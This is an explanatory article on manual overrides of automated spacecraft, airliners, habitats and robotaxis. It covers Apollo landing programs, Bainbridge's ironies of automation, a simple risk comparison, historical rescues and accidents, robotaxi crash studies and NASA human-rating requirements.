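# Manual override of automated vehicles and habitats: whether to keep it and how to make it work

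## What a manual override is and why people argue over it

A manual override is any means by which a person can stop, replace or redirect what an automated system is doing. It may be a button, a stick, a typed command or a valve handle. Airliners, crewed spacecraft and the machines that supply air and water in sealed habitats all have overrides. Engineers and pilots have argued about them since the first crewed spacecraft. Software now does much of the flying, often more steadily than a person could, yet many of the people who depend on it want to be able to overrule it. The argument is about whether they should have that power and what they need for it to be useful.

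### Kinds of override and who holds them

"Manual override" can mean several different actions. The simplest is disconnecting the automation, as when an airline pilot presses a button on the control column and the autopilot stops steering. A person can also command the vehicle's path or attitude (the direction it points), as the Apollo commanders did when they tilted the lunar module with a hand controller. This is manual control in the strict sense, though a computer often still carries out the commands.

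Choosing a new goal is a lighter intervention, because the automation keeps flying but to a different place. Apollo's landing software let the commander shift the target by nudging the same hand controller, and the computer then steered there. An abort gives up the trip's goal for safety. It may involve more automation rather than less, since aborting a lunar descent started a computer-guided return to orbit. Isolating equipment by hand bypasses the software. If someone in a habitat closes a hand valve on a leaking oxygen line, the valve stays closed whatever the computer commands.

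A trained crew may hold all of these powers. Passengers usually get far less, perhaps only a button that makes the vehicle pull over. A remote operator may be able to drive, though robotaxi companies rely mostly on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers queries from the vehicle's software or proposes a path but does not steer. Firefighters and police officers may never have trained on the vehicle they encounter, but they need a way to immobilise it, move it or cut its power. Ground control can send a spacecraft a new target or call an abort if the radio link holds and the delay is short.

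Systems also differ in whether they wait for a person before acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to decide or act, as when a car proposes a lane change and the driver must confirm it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a pilot monitors the autopilot holding altitude. Writers on spaceflight often describe any astronaut with real authority over the craft as "in the loop", which blurs this distinction.

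The type of software a person is overriding also matters. In conventional automation, engineers write the rules and equations that turn measurements into commands, so an investigator with the documents can usually work out why the machine acted as it did. A learned controller is trained by an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match examples or earn a high score. Nobody writes the rule behind any particular response, so the controller's limits are hard to list in a manual. The well-known cases in spaceflight and aviation, from the Mercury capsules through the Space Shuttle to the Boeing 737 MAX, involve conventional automation. Robotaxis are the main exception, because they use learned models to recognise what is around them and, increasingly, to decide how to drive. Apollo is therefore a good source of evidence about how people work with controls, but not about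 how a learned driver fails.

### What "manual" meant on Apollo 11

Neil Armstrong landed the lunar module on 20 July 1969 while Buzz Aldrin read out figures from the guidance computer. The National Space Society points out in its review of *Digital Apollo*, a history by David Mindell, that the lunar module was fly-by-wire, meaning that the pilot's inputs set the pitch angle and vertical speed and the computer maintained them. In the popular story, which Penguin Random House's summary of the book retells, Armstrong switched off the automatic mode, stopped monitoring the computer and relied on his own skill. Mindell, a pilot and historian of engineering at MIT, starts from that story and examines how crews and computers divided the work.

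*Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, Ragsdale's memo on guidance, navigation and control for the designers of future landers, describes the programs that the computer ran during the descent. P63 braked the craft from orbital speed. P64 brought it toward the site at an angle that let the commander see where he was going. Apollo's designers gave him three choices for the last stretch.

| Program | Horizontal motion | Rate of descent | Use |
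|---|---|---|---|
| P64, approach | Computer flies to the target, which the commander may shift | Computer | Every landing |
| P65, automatic landing | Computer cancels it | Computer holds 3 feet per second | Never flown to touchdown |
| P66, semi-automatic landing | Commander tilts the craft; computer holds the tilt | Commander sets it in steps of 1 foot per second; computer works the throttle | All six landings |
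| P67, manual landing | Commander | Commander works the throttle | Abandoned before Apollo 11, because simulations showed too high a workload |

Armstrong had little chance to look outside at first, because radar data had overloaded the computer and the resulting alarms kept the crew's attention on the panel. He said in the crew's July 1969 debriefing that they could not study the landing area until they were below 2,000 feet (Jones, 1995, *The First Lunar Landing*). Below that height, he saw a crater about 165 metres across, in a field of boulders up to two or three metres in size.

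Armstrong could have stayed in P64 and shifted the landing target, but he never used that function. It might not have helped him, because a person who redirects an automated system needs to know where it is already heading. Paul Fjeld, a contributor to Jones's commentary, notes that sloshing propellant was rocking the craft at one to two degrees per second, which made the sighting scale on the window unreliable, and that the computer's actual target was more than 500 feet from where Armstrong thought it was.

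Armstrong took over at about 500 feet, roughly two minutes and twenty seconds before touchdown. He moved a switch from automatic to attitude hold and clicked the descent-rate switch, which put the computer into program P66. From then on, he pushed the hand controller to rotate the craft, and when he released it, the autopilot fired small thrusters to hold the new angle. The computer throttled the main engine to keep the descent rate he had last selected.

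Armstrong steered by tilting the lander. The engine pushed along the craft's vertical axis, so leaning back turned part of the thrust against the forward motion. When a lander sinks at a steady rate, the upward part of its thrust balances lunar gravity, g, and the horizontal braking is g × tan θ, where θ is the tilt from vertical. Jones gives the tilt as about 18 degrees before the takeover and about 5 degrees after it. With g at 1.62 metres per second squared, that cuts the braking to about a quarter, from roughly 0.53 to 0.14 metres per second squared (the true values were somewhat higher, because Armstrong was also slowing the descent). He therefore crossed the crater by braking much less, not by accelerating, and at some 64 kilometres an hour he needed about nine seconds to cross it. Every change of tilt altered how much thrust pointed upward, and the computer corrected the throttle each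 time, which Armstrong would have had to do himself in P67.

According to NASA's mission report, reprinted in History Moments (2011), the automatic descent would have ended in the boulder field, and Ragsdale thinks the automatic program, P65, would probably have crashed. A safe automatic landing can't be ruled out, because the computer's exact target is uncertain. But the computer could not detect boulders and Armstrong could see them, which is a strong reason to have someone aboard who can pick the landing place. It is a weaker reason for flying by hand, because a target shift that worked properly might also have avoided the boulders. The detour also used about 530 pounds of propellant. Armstrong landed with roughly 670 usable pounds left, while each of the other five commanders had 1,100 to 1,200.

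Aldrin recalled that the crew had planned all along to take over at about 500 feet, so the manual phase was not an emergency measure. This is relevant to the current dispute between NASA and SpaceX over how much manual control the Starship lunar lander should give its crew. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax* cites NASA's inspector general as pointing out that crews had to engage backup manual controls on all six Apollo landings. All six did use P66, but calling it a backup wrongly suggests that the crews took over because something had failed. Mindell, in a passage quoted by HuffPost's *Peculiar Books Reviewed*, grants that pride had something to do with keeping astronauts in command, but also calls the arrangement "a well-articulated technical philosophy." He told Dizikes (2015), in *Should cars be fully driverless?*, that Apollo's engineers used their sophisticated computer "not to push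 people out, but to give them true control over the landing."

One weakness of the arrangement was that once Armstrong had selected P66, he could not hand the landing back to P65. Later software let the commander give the computer control of horizontal motion and take it back, though according to Fjeld no commander who had that option used it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Armstrong was about as well prepared to take the controls as anyone could be. He had spent 285 of his 959 training hours in lunar module simulators, not counting his flights in a jet-supported trainer, and he had checked the hand controller little more than a minute before he needed it. Most people who hold an override are less well prepared, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) explains in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with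 some examples from the flight deck.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates the tasks he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, an arbitrary set that nobody has thought much about supporting. These tasks amount to watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly in a few steps, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. The operator will also find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they should be more skilled and less busy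 than usual.

It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves in general and of what it has been doing in the last half-hour. She noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who takes the controls in response to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

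Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

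Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that do their harm within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she proposed that operators regularly take hands-on control or practice in a simulator, but she did not call for a return to manual operation. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training operators.

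She reports no experiment of her own in the paper, and some steps in her argument have better support than others. The vigilance finding comes from people watching for rare signals, and pilots usually have more to do than that. Later experiments on pilots and drivers have tested the claim about fading skill more directly. Still, the argument has lasted. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looks for places in three technology-dependent fields where the ironies persist, and *AI and the ironies of automation* applies them to office workers who supervise AI agents. Learned systems may worsen one of the difficulties she described. She advised that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow. Engineers can build conventional software that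 way, with some loss of efficiency, but it is much less clear how to build a learned controller that meets the same requirement.

### Rescuers and causes of accidents

People who want to keep manual control argue that engineers can prepare software only for situations they have imagined, or similar ones, and that a person must handle the rest or nobody will. On the Shuttle's first flight in 1981, the thrusters began to oscillate in yaw at about Mach 20, during the first automatic roll reversal. The commander, John Young, stopped the oscillation by switching to manual steering, and according to Ragsdale he flew the remaining reversals by hand as well. Apollo 13 is the other standard example. HuffPost's reviewer argues that if its crew had been only passengers, they would have died while ground control looked on. This is plausible, although people on the ground also worked out much of what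 the crew did. Mindell points to more ordinary interventions. He told Dizikes that airline pilots are always making minor corrections and catching other people's mistakes, and that the safety of flying depends partly on this. He also predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Robotaxis have since gone into paid service with nobody at the wheel, though their operators keep people on call elsewhere.

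Opponents of a manual override point out that it is available on every trip, including the great majority on which the automation is working properly. A person who is startled, out of practice or mistaken can then turn a safe flight into a dangerous one. On the third Shuttle flight, the automatic system flew the approach down to about 125 feet. The crew then took over, and the switch caused what Ragsdale calls a severe pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections feed the swings he is trying to stop. Even talented pilots can make such mistakes. On Gemini IV in 1965, Jim McDivitt tried to fly up to a spent rocket stage as if joining another aircraft in formation, and failed because a spacecraft in orbit may have to slow down to catch up. Armstrong wanted astronauts to fly the Saturn V rocket off the launch pad, but simulations had shown that human reflexes were too slow.

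The same event can be used to argue for and against manual control. When systems failed on Scott Carpenter's Mercury flight in 1962, he took manual control and returned to Earth about 250 miles off course. In a review of Mindell's book, Ganssle reports that some people took the flight as proof that a capsule needs a pilot, while others loudly blamed Carpenter for flying it badly.

The record doesn't show which of them was right in general, because it has no fully automatic landings to compare with the manual ones. No Apollo crew let P65 fly to touchdown, and no crew in 135 Shuttle flights let the automatic landing system finish a landing.

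## Deciding whether an override makes a vehicle safer

A designer deciding whether a new vehicle should have an override can roughly estimate how many accidents it would prevent and how many it would cause per trip. The Apollo and Shuttle landings don't offer a direct comparison, because nobody can repeat them without manual control.

### The comparison of risks

Let p be the chance per trip that the automation fails in a way that would be fatal without intervention, and r the chance that a person then intervenes successfully. Let q be the chance that a person takes over when the automation is working properly, and h the chance that such a needless takeover is fatal.

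Without an override, the chance of a fatal accident on a trip is simply p. With one, an accident can happen in two ways. The automation may fail and the person may not recover, which has a chance of p × (1 − r). Or the automation may be working and the person may take over and crash, which has a chance of (1 − p) × q × h. The override makes the vehicle safer if these two chances add up to less than p, which is the same as saying that

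p × r > (1 − p) × q × h.

The left side is the accidents the override prevents, and the right side is the accidents it causes. To compare them using invented figures, suppose a person rescues six failing trips in ten (r = 0.6), takes over needlessly on one trip in fifty (q = 0.02), and crashes in one of every fifty needless takeovers (h = 0.02).

| Chance that the automation fails fatally (p) | Accidents prevented per 1,000 trips | Accidents caused per 1,000 trips | Net effect of the override |
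|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 fewer |
| 1 in 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.40 | None |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.28 more |

As automation improves, a person has fewer failures to correct but still takes over needlessly at the same rate. The same person with the same controls can therefore make a vehicle with unreliable automation safer and one with reliable automation more dangerous. This is one reason people who work on different vehicles can disagree about overrides without either side being wrong.

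A designer can also change the right side. If a guarded switch or a clearer display cut needless takeovers to one trip in 500, the break-even point would move from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 15,000, and the override would help even at p = 1 in 5,000. But the guard might also slow down a person who needed the switch, which would lower r. The rate of needless takeovers and r tend to rise and fall together, because someone who takes over at the first odd reading will catch more failures and interrupt more good trips than someone who waits to be sure.

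*Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out a similar rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on the decision theory that engineers use for detecting signals. The answer depends on how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is to begin with, and the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions. An override differs a little because it leaves both the person and the machine in place, but any serious calculation should still include the losses. The four-letter version treats every trip as either fatal or fine, so it misses the loss when a needless takeover spoils a billion-dollar mission without killing anyone.

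The simple version also leaves out other things. Hand controllers, windows and training take mass and money that could have gone to a second computer or more propellant, so the override should be compared with the best other use of those resources. The override can also develop a fault of its own, such as a short circuit that disconnects a healthy autopilot. If s is the chance per trip that such a fault is fatal, s has to be subtracted from the benefit. A single value of r also ignores differences in the time available, since a person has almost no chance against a failure that kills in two seconds and a good chance against one that leaves three hours. It is better to do the calculation separately for each kind of failure and each phase of the trip. The result may well be an override that is enabled in orbit but disabled during launch.

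### When nobody knows how reliable the automation is

The hardest number to get for a new vehicle is p. Suppose the engineers are split evenly between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. The average is about 1 in 900, and with the other figures unchanged, the override prevents about 0.26 more accidents per 1,000 trips than it causes. It would still make the vehicle safer if the 1-in-500 estimate had only about a 30% chance of being right, since the break-even point is about 26%. The break-even point is below 50% because leaving out a needed override leads to 0.80 more accidents per 1,000 trips, while including an unneeded one leads to 0.28 more.

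Flying the vehicle is a slow way to settle the question. A standard rule of thumb is that after n trips in a row without a fatal failure, one can be 95% confident that the chance of such a failure is below 3/n per trip. Showing that p is under 1 in 1,500 would therefore take about 4,500 clean trips, and no crewed spacecraft has made even a tenth that many. Trips on which the crew took over don't count as clean, because nobody knows what the automation would have done. Engineers supplement the flight record with uncrewed flights, simulations and component tests, but the value of these depends on which failures someone thought to include.

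Much of the case for an override on a new spacecraft comes from not knowing p, so the case should weaken as the spacecraft's record grows. Both q and h are also uncertain, but a developer can estimate them much sooner than p because a simulator can produce hundreds of takeovers in a few weeks.

### Three early rescues

Early crewed spacecraft were unreliable. Gordon Cooper flew the last Mercury capsule, Faith 7, in May 1963. Late in the 22-orbit flight, a warning light wrongly indicated that the capsule had begun to slow for re-entry. Over the next two orbits Cooper lost his attitude readings, and then an electrical fault cut power to the automatic control system. Carbon dioxide was also building up in his suit. He lined the capsule up by eye against the horizon, held it there with the hand controller, fired the braking rockets on John Glenn's radioed count, and steered through re-entry.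 He came down about seven kilometres from the recovery ship.

Mercury had no onboard computer, so Cooper was replacing wired electronics rather than software. The trouble developed over several hours, which gave him and ground controllers time to agree on a procedure before he had to carry it out. His flight is good evidence that a trained pilot can take over from a failed control system when the failure is slow and obvious. A second automatic system with its own power supply might also have taken over, but Mercury didn't carry one that could.

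In March 1965, the day after Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk, the automatic system on the Soviet capsule Voskhod 2 failed to orient it for its braking burn. Leonov and the commander, Pavel Belyayev, stayed up for another orbit and oriented it by hand. By the usual account, they had to leave their seats to use the optical sight and then return to them to restore the capsule's balance before firing the engine, which delayed the burn by about 46 seconds. The capsule was travelling at nearly eight kilometres a second, so it overshot by roughly 360 kilometres and landed in a snowbound forest, where the crew spent two nights. The manual control probably saved them, but the rescue was more dangerous than it needed to be because the designers had not arranged the cabin so that a crew could see out and fire the engine from the same position.

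Gemini 8, in March 1966, is a less clear case of overriding automation. Neil Armstrong and David Scott had docked with an unmanned Agena rocket stage when the joined craft began to roll. A thruster on their own capsule was firing continuously, most likely because of a short circuit. They suspected the Agena and undocked, but without its mass the capsule spun faster, reaching about one turn per second. Armstrong then shut off the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry. This used about three-quarters of the re-entry propellant, and the mission rules required an early return.

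The Gemini 8 crew survived because they could isolate a faulty group of thrusters and use a second group instead. No control program had made a bad decision. The crew were between ground stations when the spin began, so nobody else could have acted in time. Their first diagnosis was wrong, which matters when setting r because a recovery may start by making things worse.

These cases are famous because the crews survived, so they can't be used to estimate r, but they do give a rough idea of p. The two countries had made only 18 crewed orbital flights up to and including Gemini 8. If all three failures would have killed the crew without manual control, p was about 1 in 6, and if only one would have, it was 1 in 18. At rates like these, an override is worth having even if the crew is clumsy with it.

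### What airline pilots do on ordinary flights

Rescues by airliner crews are much harder to see. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA assessment by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), points out that the industry collects a great deal of data on errors and very little on what crews do when a flight goes well. It cites a US working group on flight-deck automation, which reported that on 20% of flights the aircraft has a malfunction that requires the crew to intervene. Most of these recoveries are seamless, so nobody investigates them.

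In a talk the same year, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, the lead author compared that figure with the accident record as a thought experiment (Holbrook, 2019). Between 2007 and 2016, there were 244 million jet departures worldwide and 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If crews managed a malfunction on 20% of the flights that ended safely, they did so on about 49 million flights.

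The 20% figure does not separate deadly malfunctions from trivial ones, which may need the crew only to reset a switch and note it in the log, so the 49 million should not be read as crashes averted. Holbrook's numbers can still be used in the comparison of risks. Suppose, harshly, that having pilots aboard caused all 310 accidents. That is 1.3 per million departures, compared with 400 per million for the imaginary operator above. With r kept at 0.6, pilots would be worth having if the automation alone failed fatally more often than about once in 470,000 flights. Since a fifth of flights have a malfunction, this would be true if more than about one malfunction in 94,000 would have been fatal without a crew.

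The real proportion on today's airliners seems unlikely to be lower than that, because their designers counted on having two pilots to deal with malfunctions. But the calculation has little bearing on an aircraft designed from the start to fly without pilots, because its automation would handle many of the malfunctions itself. The calculation also combines fatal and non-fatal accidents, and it counts against pilots their errors in tasks that no autopilot would have done for them.

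The argument still lacks a measured value of r. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* reports the same gap in the data, noting that statistics list the flight crew as a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft, but that there are few or no figures for accidents that crews have averted. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, therefore used a Boeing 737-800 simulator to test what pilots contribute after a hydraulic failure. This method is slow because it covers one kind of failure at a time, but it can produce a measured value of r.

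Crews handle more than malfunctions. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the published arrival path. They don't claim that crews prevented accidents on the other flights, because nobody has established why those flights deviated, though avoiding storms is a likely reason. If many of the deviations were sensible, automation that followed the published path exactly would need a person or additional software to make the same adjustments.

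### Harm done through human access

One famous case on the right side of the inequality is SpaceShipTwo, a suborbital rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic. Its twin tail booms, called the feather, could rotate upward by 60 degrees to steady and slow the craft during re-entry. Locks held the feather down during the climb. On a test flight on 31 October 2014, the copilot released the locks at about Mach 0.82 instead of the planned Mach 1.4. Aerodynamic forces overpowered the actuators and raised the feather, and the craft broke apart within about four seconds of his saying "unlocking". The copilot died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

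According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), the copilot was experienced and had done 112 simulator runs in less than three months without once unlocking the feather early. But he was working from memory, under vibration and acceleration that the simulator did not reproduce and that he had not felt for 18 months. He was also short of time, because a caution message would appear at Mach 1.5, less than three seconds after the right moment to unlock, and the crew would have to abort if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.8. The pilot was too busy to check the speed before the copilot moved the handle.

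The procedure called for unlocking the feather early so that the crew would discover any jammed locks before they were committed to a re-entry that depended on it. This guarded against a mechanical failure but added a human action that would destroy the vehicle if performed a few seconds too soon. In the model's terms, h was close to 1 in that part of the flight, and Scaled had in effect set q to zero by assuming in its hazard analysis that trained pilots would always operate the feather correctly. The FAA decided that the analysis did not meet its rules on human error, but then issued waivers. According to the NTSB, it did so without understanding whether Scaled's precautions would protect against a single fatal mistake. The board's probable cause, quoted by CBS News, listed the company's failure to guard against such a mistake first and the copilot's action after it.

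The copilot in the SpaceShipTwo accident was doing a routine manual job at the wrong time, not overriding automation, although the accident is often cited as a warning against manual control. A lock that could not open between certain speeds would have stopped him and still left the crew their controls. The accident is strong evidence that designers should look for any manual action that is fatal in some phase of flight and block it in that phase, but it doesn't show whether pilots take over from autopilots too readily.

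The model doesn't include a person who wants to crash, as the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 did. On 24 March 2015 the captain of the Airbus A320 left the cockpit during the cruise. About half a minute later the co-pilot changed the autopilot's selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. The autopilot, which was conventional software working normally, flew the descent and stayed engaged until the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps ten minutes later, killing all 150 people aboard.

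The co-pilot kept the others out by locking the cockpit door. The French BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) describes how the lock worked. In case the pilots became incapacitated, a crew member outside could type an emergency code that sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for fifteen seconds and then unlocked the door for five. But a pilot inside could move a switch to LOCK, which cancelled the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could repeat this any number of times. The code let the crew in the cabin override the lock, and the switch let a pilot override the code, to keep out a hijacker who had learned it. The designers had to decide whom to trust with final control of the door, and they chose whoever was in the cockpit.

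Removing the co-pilot's sidestick would not have prevented the crash, because he only had to choose a goal for the automation. People who use the case to argue for less manual control therefore have to argue that another person or some software should be able to overrule the pilot, which is a stronger claim. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which can pull an aircraft up by itself, could do this, as could remote control from the ground. Either system would sometimes intervene needlessly, and attackers could also try to break into a remote link. The case doesn't show how often well-meaning pilots take over without cause.

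### What robotaxi crash rates can and cannot settle

Robotaxis, which drive with learned models, provide the largest body of evidence on vehicles with nobody at the wheel. The newest comparison with human drivers that has clearly passed peer review appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver behind the wheel and sorts the crashes into eleven groups. Its human benchmark uses state figures for miles driven and police-reported crashes.

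The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to Human Progress's summary of the study, there were 96% fewer of these crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. The summary also gives reductions of 93% for single-vehicle crashes, 92% for crashes with pedestrians, and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers outside the company, reached a similar conclusion but found a smaller effect. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and their study covers 2021 to 2024. In those years, robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes to the government, while around half of all crashes between ordinary drivers go unreported. To make the records comparable, the researchers read the companies' accounts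 of each crash and kept only those where they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes they kept, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years.

Results varied widely around the average. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, which had few crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their rates.

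Insurance claims suggest that old cars account for little of Waymo's advantage over the human benchmark, though that benchmark also includes drunk drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage figures, and its results are consistent with this. Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the roads where they operate.

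Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would average fewer than one over the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study. By its own count, Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, and human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance.

Even a firm figure for deaths would not show whether an override makes a vehicle safer. Crash rates compare the automated service with a person who drives the whole way, whereas an override adds a person to the automation for the few minutes when it is failing. Suppose that robotaxis have 1.3 crashes per million miles, including 0.3 that happen after the car has visibly failed, for example by halting on a railway crossing. A control that let someone move the car might prevent half of those 0.3 crashes and cause 0.05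 new ones through misuse, which would lower the overall rate to 1.2. If people misused it five times as often, the rate would rise to 1.4. The published advantage over human drivers would be the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell which is true.

The published rates also don't measure software alone, since Waymo has staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. Human mistakes are mostly independent of one another, but a fleet runs the same software everywhere. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions may therefore be absent from tens of millions of ordinary miles and then affect hundreds of cars on the same evening. A city deciding who should act when that happens needs to know how the cars fail, how much time there is before someone gets hurt, and whether the person within reach can do anything useful in that time.

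## What standards and laws ask for

Regulators often have to decide whether a vehicle needs an override before anyone knows how often its automation will fail. NASA's rules are in NASA-STD-8719.29, the technical requirements for human-rating, the agency's process for certifying that a space system is fit to carry people. NASA approved the standard in December 2023, but it copied the rules unchanged from an older directive, NPR 8705.2, and left many of its own experts' comments for a later revision (NASA, 2023).

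### When a spacecraft crew must be able to take over

Under the general rule in clause 4.4.1, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent an abort or a catastrophic event, which roughly means one that kills or permanently disables someone aboard. The rule doesn't require a switch for every part. In NASA's example, a crew member probably could not work the separate valves that meter an engine's propellant, but could use a throttle that moves several of them together.

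Clause 4.4.2 covers the top-level software, which can start an abort, reconfigure the vehicle or change its mode. The crew must be able to override it unless the change to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event. NASA explains this exception only by saying that the transition has to be feasible. The wording suggests that the exception concerns the moment of handover. Suppose a vehicle is unstable and its software makes corrections many times a second. If the software stopped, the vehicle might tumble fatally before even a skilled pilot could move a stick. A designer can't use this exception merely because they believe the software flies better than a person. The program and NASA's Technical Authorities, officials whose funding is independent of the program, decide how to apply the clause and record the decision in the certification plan.

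The launch-abort rules show how people and software can share one decision. The spacecraft must start an abort by itself when it detects that the rocket is about to fail, because a person would be too slow. The crew and ground control must each be able to start one too, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. Under clause 4.4.2, the crew must also be able to stop an automatic abort if doing so would not be catastrophic. (A note in the abort section refers readers to clause 4.3.2 for this, which is about emergency equipment. The reference is probably left over from the older directive's numbering.)

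Clause 4.5.1 requires manual control of the spacecraft's flight path and attitude. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command any path that the flight control system can fly. NASA considers a separate flight control system the most robust arrangement because it would still work if the main one failed. Choosing from a menu of options in the guidance software does not count as manual control. Apollo's P66 program would probably meet the requirement, because Armstrong could choose the lander's tilt and rate of descent, but shifting the landing target in P64 would not be enough.

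The exception to clause 4.5.1 covers the atmospheric part of the climb from Earth, roughly the first 100,000 feet. A rocket has to stay close to a planned path and angle there, or the air will overload or overheat it. The crew usually can't know those limits except from the guidance system, so a pilot flying by hand could only follow the guidance, with no advantage over automatic control. The exception applies only after someone determines that the structural and thermal margins cancel the benefits of manual control. The requirement also doesn't apply when the vehicle can't be steered, as when a capsule is hanging under its parachutes.

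Clause 4.5.2 of the standard also requires a spacecraft with no faults to score 1, 2 or 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how hard a craft is to fly, from 1 (best) to 10. The crew also need displays, windows or video good enough to fly by, and NASA expects engineers to check these in a cockpit.

The standard also requires the vehicle to survive at least one inadvertent action by anyone who commands it, including people on the ground, even after a part has failed. SpaceShipTwo probably would not have met this requirement, since moving one handle a few seconds early destroyed it. The standard did not apply to SpaceShipTwo because it was not flying for NASA.

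### Landers and other deep-space vehicles

NPR 8705.2 still governs the Orion capsule and the Space Launch System rocket that carries it. For the other crewed vehicles on its Moon missions, including landers, NASA uses HEOMD-003, whose current text is *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024). NASA expects to buy some of these vehicles from companies, and its program managers must put the requirements into contracts or other agreements. They can pass on a requirement as written or divide it among several vehicles. Checking what NASA requires of a company therefore means reading the contract as well as HEOMD-003.

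HEOMD-003 repeats the override clause almost word for word, but its manual-control clause has no exception, and the discussion of the climb from Earth has moved to a note below it. This changes little for launch, because Orion carries the crew up under the other rules. It matters more for a lunar lander, because neither the clause nor the note exempts the descent to the Moon. A company that wants to give its crew less than manual control during the landing has to obtain relief from the requirement.

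Another note explains why a spare computer may not be enough. If several computers run the same software, one unexpected condition can stop them all at once, and restarting them may take longer than the time to effect, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. Bayt lists three ways to deal with this. NASA prefers a redundant set of capabilities that can control the hazard completely, possibly with different software. If there is time, the crew or the system may instead recover the software. Otherwise the program can ask NASA to accept the risk. Manual control could help provide the first kind of protection, but only if the crew's commands don't pass through the failed software.

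### Permission not to comply

NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010) defines relief from a requirement as a deviation if a program requests it before the requirement is under formal change control, and as a waiver if the request comes later. A design that falls within a written exception needs neither, because it already complies.

The program must report its requests for relief under HEOMD-003, with a justification for each, at every major review from the first requirements review to the operational readiness review. The best guide to writing a justification is Bayt's list of questions for a related request, an exemption from the rule that a vehicle must survive any single failure. The answers should resemble the case for a waiver, including why compliance is impractical, how long the crew are exposed to the hazard and how soon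 it would harm them. Reviewers also look at tests, flight history and the effect on the calculated risk.

Four officials must then concur: NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, its chief engineer, its chief health and medical officer, and the director of Johnson Space Center. The head of the Exploration Systems Development Mission Directorate, which runs the Moon program, must endorse the request and is accountable for accepting the risk. That official also has missions to deliver, so the independence of the other four is an important check. NASA's Associate Administrator later decides whether to certify the vehicle. For vehicles directly under the older directive, the human-rating authority is NASA's Administrator.

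A waiver leaves a hazard unchanged but records that named people know about it and have accepted it, as NASA did when it granted SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule a waiver. Anyone judging a vehicle should therefore ask to see its waivers, because a certificate alone won't show which requirements the vehicle failed to meet.

### Taking over from an airliner's autopilot

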